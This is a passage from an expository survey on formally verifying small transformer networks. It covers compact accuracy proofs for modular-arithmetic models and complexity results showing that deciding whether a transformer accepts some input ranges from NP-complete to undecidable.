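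The proof compares the trained network with an idealized one built from the explanation. For each pair, it checks that the idealized network's margin exceeds a bound on how far the trained network's outputs can differ from the idealized ones. The idealized network treats all pairs symmetrically, so its margin is the same for all 14,400. The difference between the two networks still needs a separate bound for each pair.

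For a group of size G and a fixed number of neurons, this makes the work grow as G² instead of G³. In practice, the proof ran three times as fast as brute force. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

Wu and colleagues also tried a proof that is closer to a case split. According to an earlier explanation, each neuron gives the same output for every element in certain blocks, called cosets. If that were exactly true, the program could check one element per block. But the explanation left too much about the neurons unspecified, and the bounds were useless once the program assumed the worst about the rest. A label based on attention has the same weakness if it omits something the network uses.

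*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier researchers had explained most parts of these networks but treated the perceptron as a black box. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the perceptron's ReLUs carry out a kind of numerical integration, and understanding this lets a program bound the error in linear time. Some networks trained on this task have constant attention, so their proofs cannot be split into cases by attention pattern.

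### Verifying transformers in general

The cubic proof is fast because it exploits a simple network. General results show that no method can be fast for every transformer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts any input. Whether a transformer ever gives a wrong answer is a question of this kind, where "accepts" means "makes a mistake".

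*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies the same question for transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position, with ties going to the leftmost or rightmost.

| Transformers | Input lengths | Difficulty of finding an accepted input |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention with expressive scores and position vectors | Any | Undecidable |
| The same | At most k, with k written as k marks | NP-complete |
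| The same | At most k, with k written in digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-precision numbers, arbitrary position vectors | Any | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
| One attended position per head | Any | EXPSPACE-complete |

The second row is the closest to a proof for a fixed sequence length. It means that no program can always find a mistake in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is weaker than saying that the search must take exponential time. One run of the network is enough to confirm an accepted input. In the third row, a number with few digits can allow extremely long inputs. NEXPTIME is the class of problems solvable with an exponentially long search for a checkable answer, and EXPSPACE is the class solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The hardest problems in either class provably have no polynomial-time solution, whether or not P = NP.

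The last result relies on small transformers being able to check very large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe inputs that list the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, each followed by a separator. At every separator, a head attends to the previous separator, and the network checks that the number has risen by one. Inputs can also arrange these counts in rows, and the network can compare each entry with the one above it. This lets a transformer of size polynomial in n reject every input shorter than 2^(2^n) tokens and still accept a longer one, so a mistake could first appear on inputs too long to test.

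These results do not rule out fast proofs for particular networks. They concern the hardest transformers in each class, which usually have several layers, and problems that require a definite yes or no, whereas a lower bound on accuracy can leave difficult inputs uncounted. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformers that cannot encode large counters, because those may be easier to verify. They also show that some restrictions on which positions heads can attend to and how they break ties lower the problem's complexity from EXPSPACE to NEXPTIME. They leave for future work how compactly softmax transformers can describe such inputs.

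There is little practical work on verifying transformers, and Bollig knows of only a few papers on the subject. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates language-model transformers into weighted automata, simple machines that read a sequence and give it a numerical score. Existing tools can analyze these machines, but the translation takes exponential work. The paper lists using attention patterns as one possible way to reduce that work.
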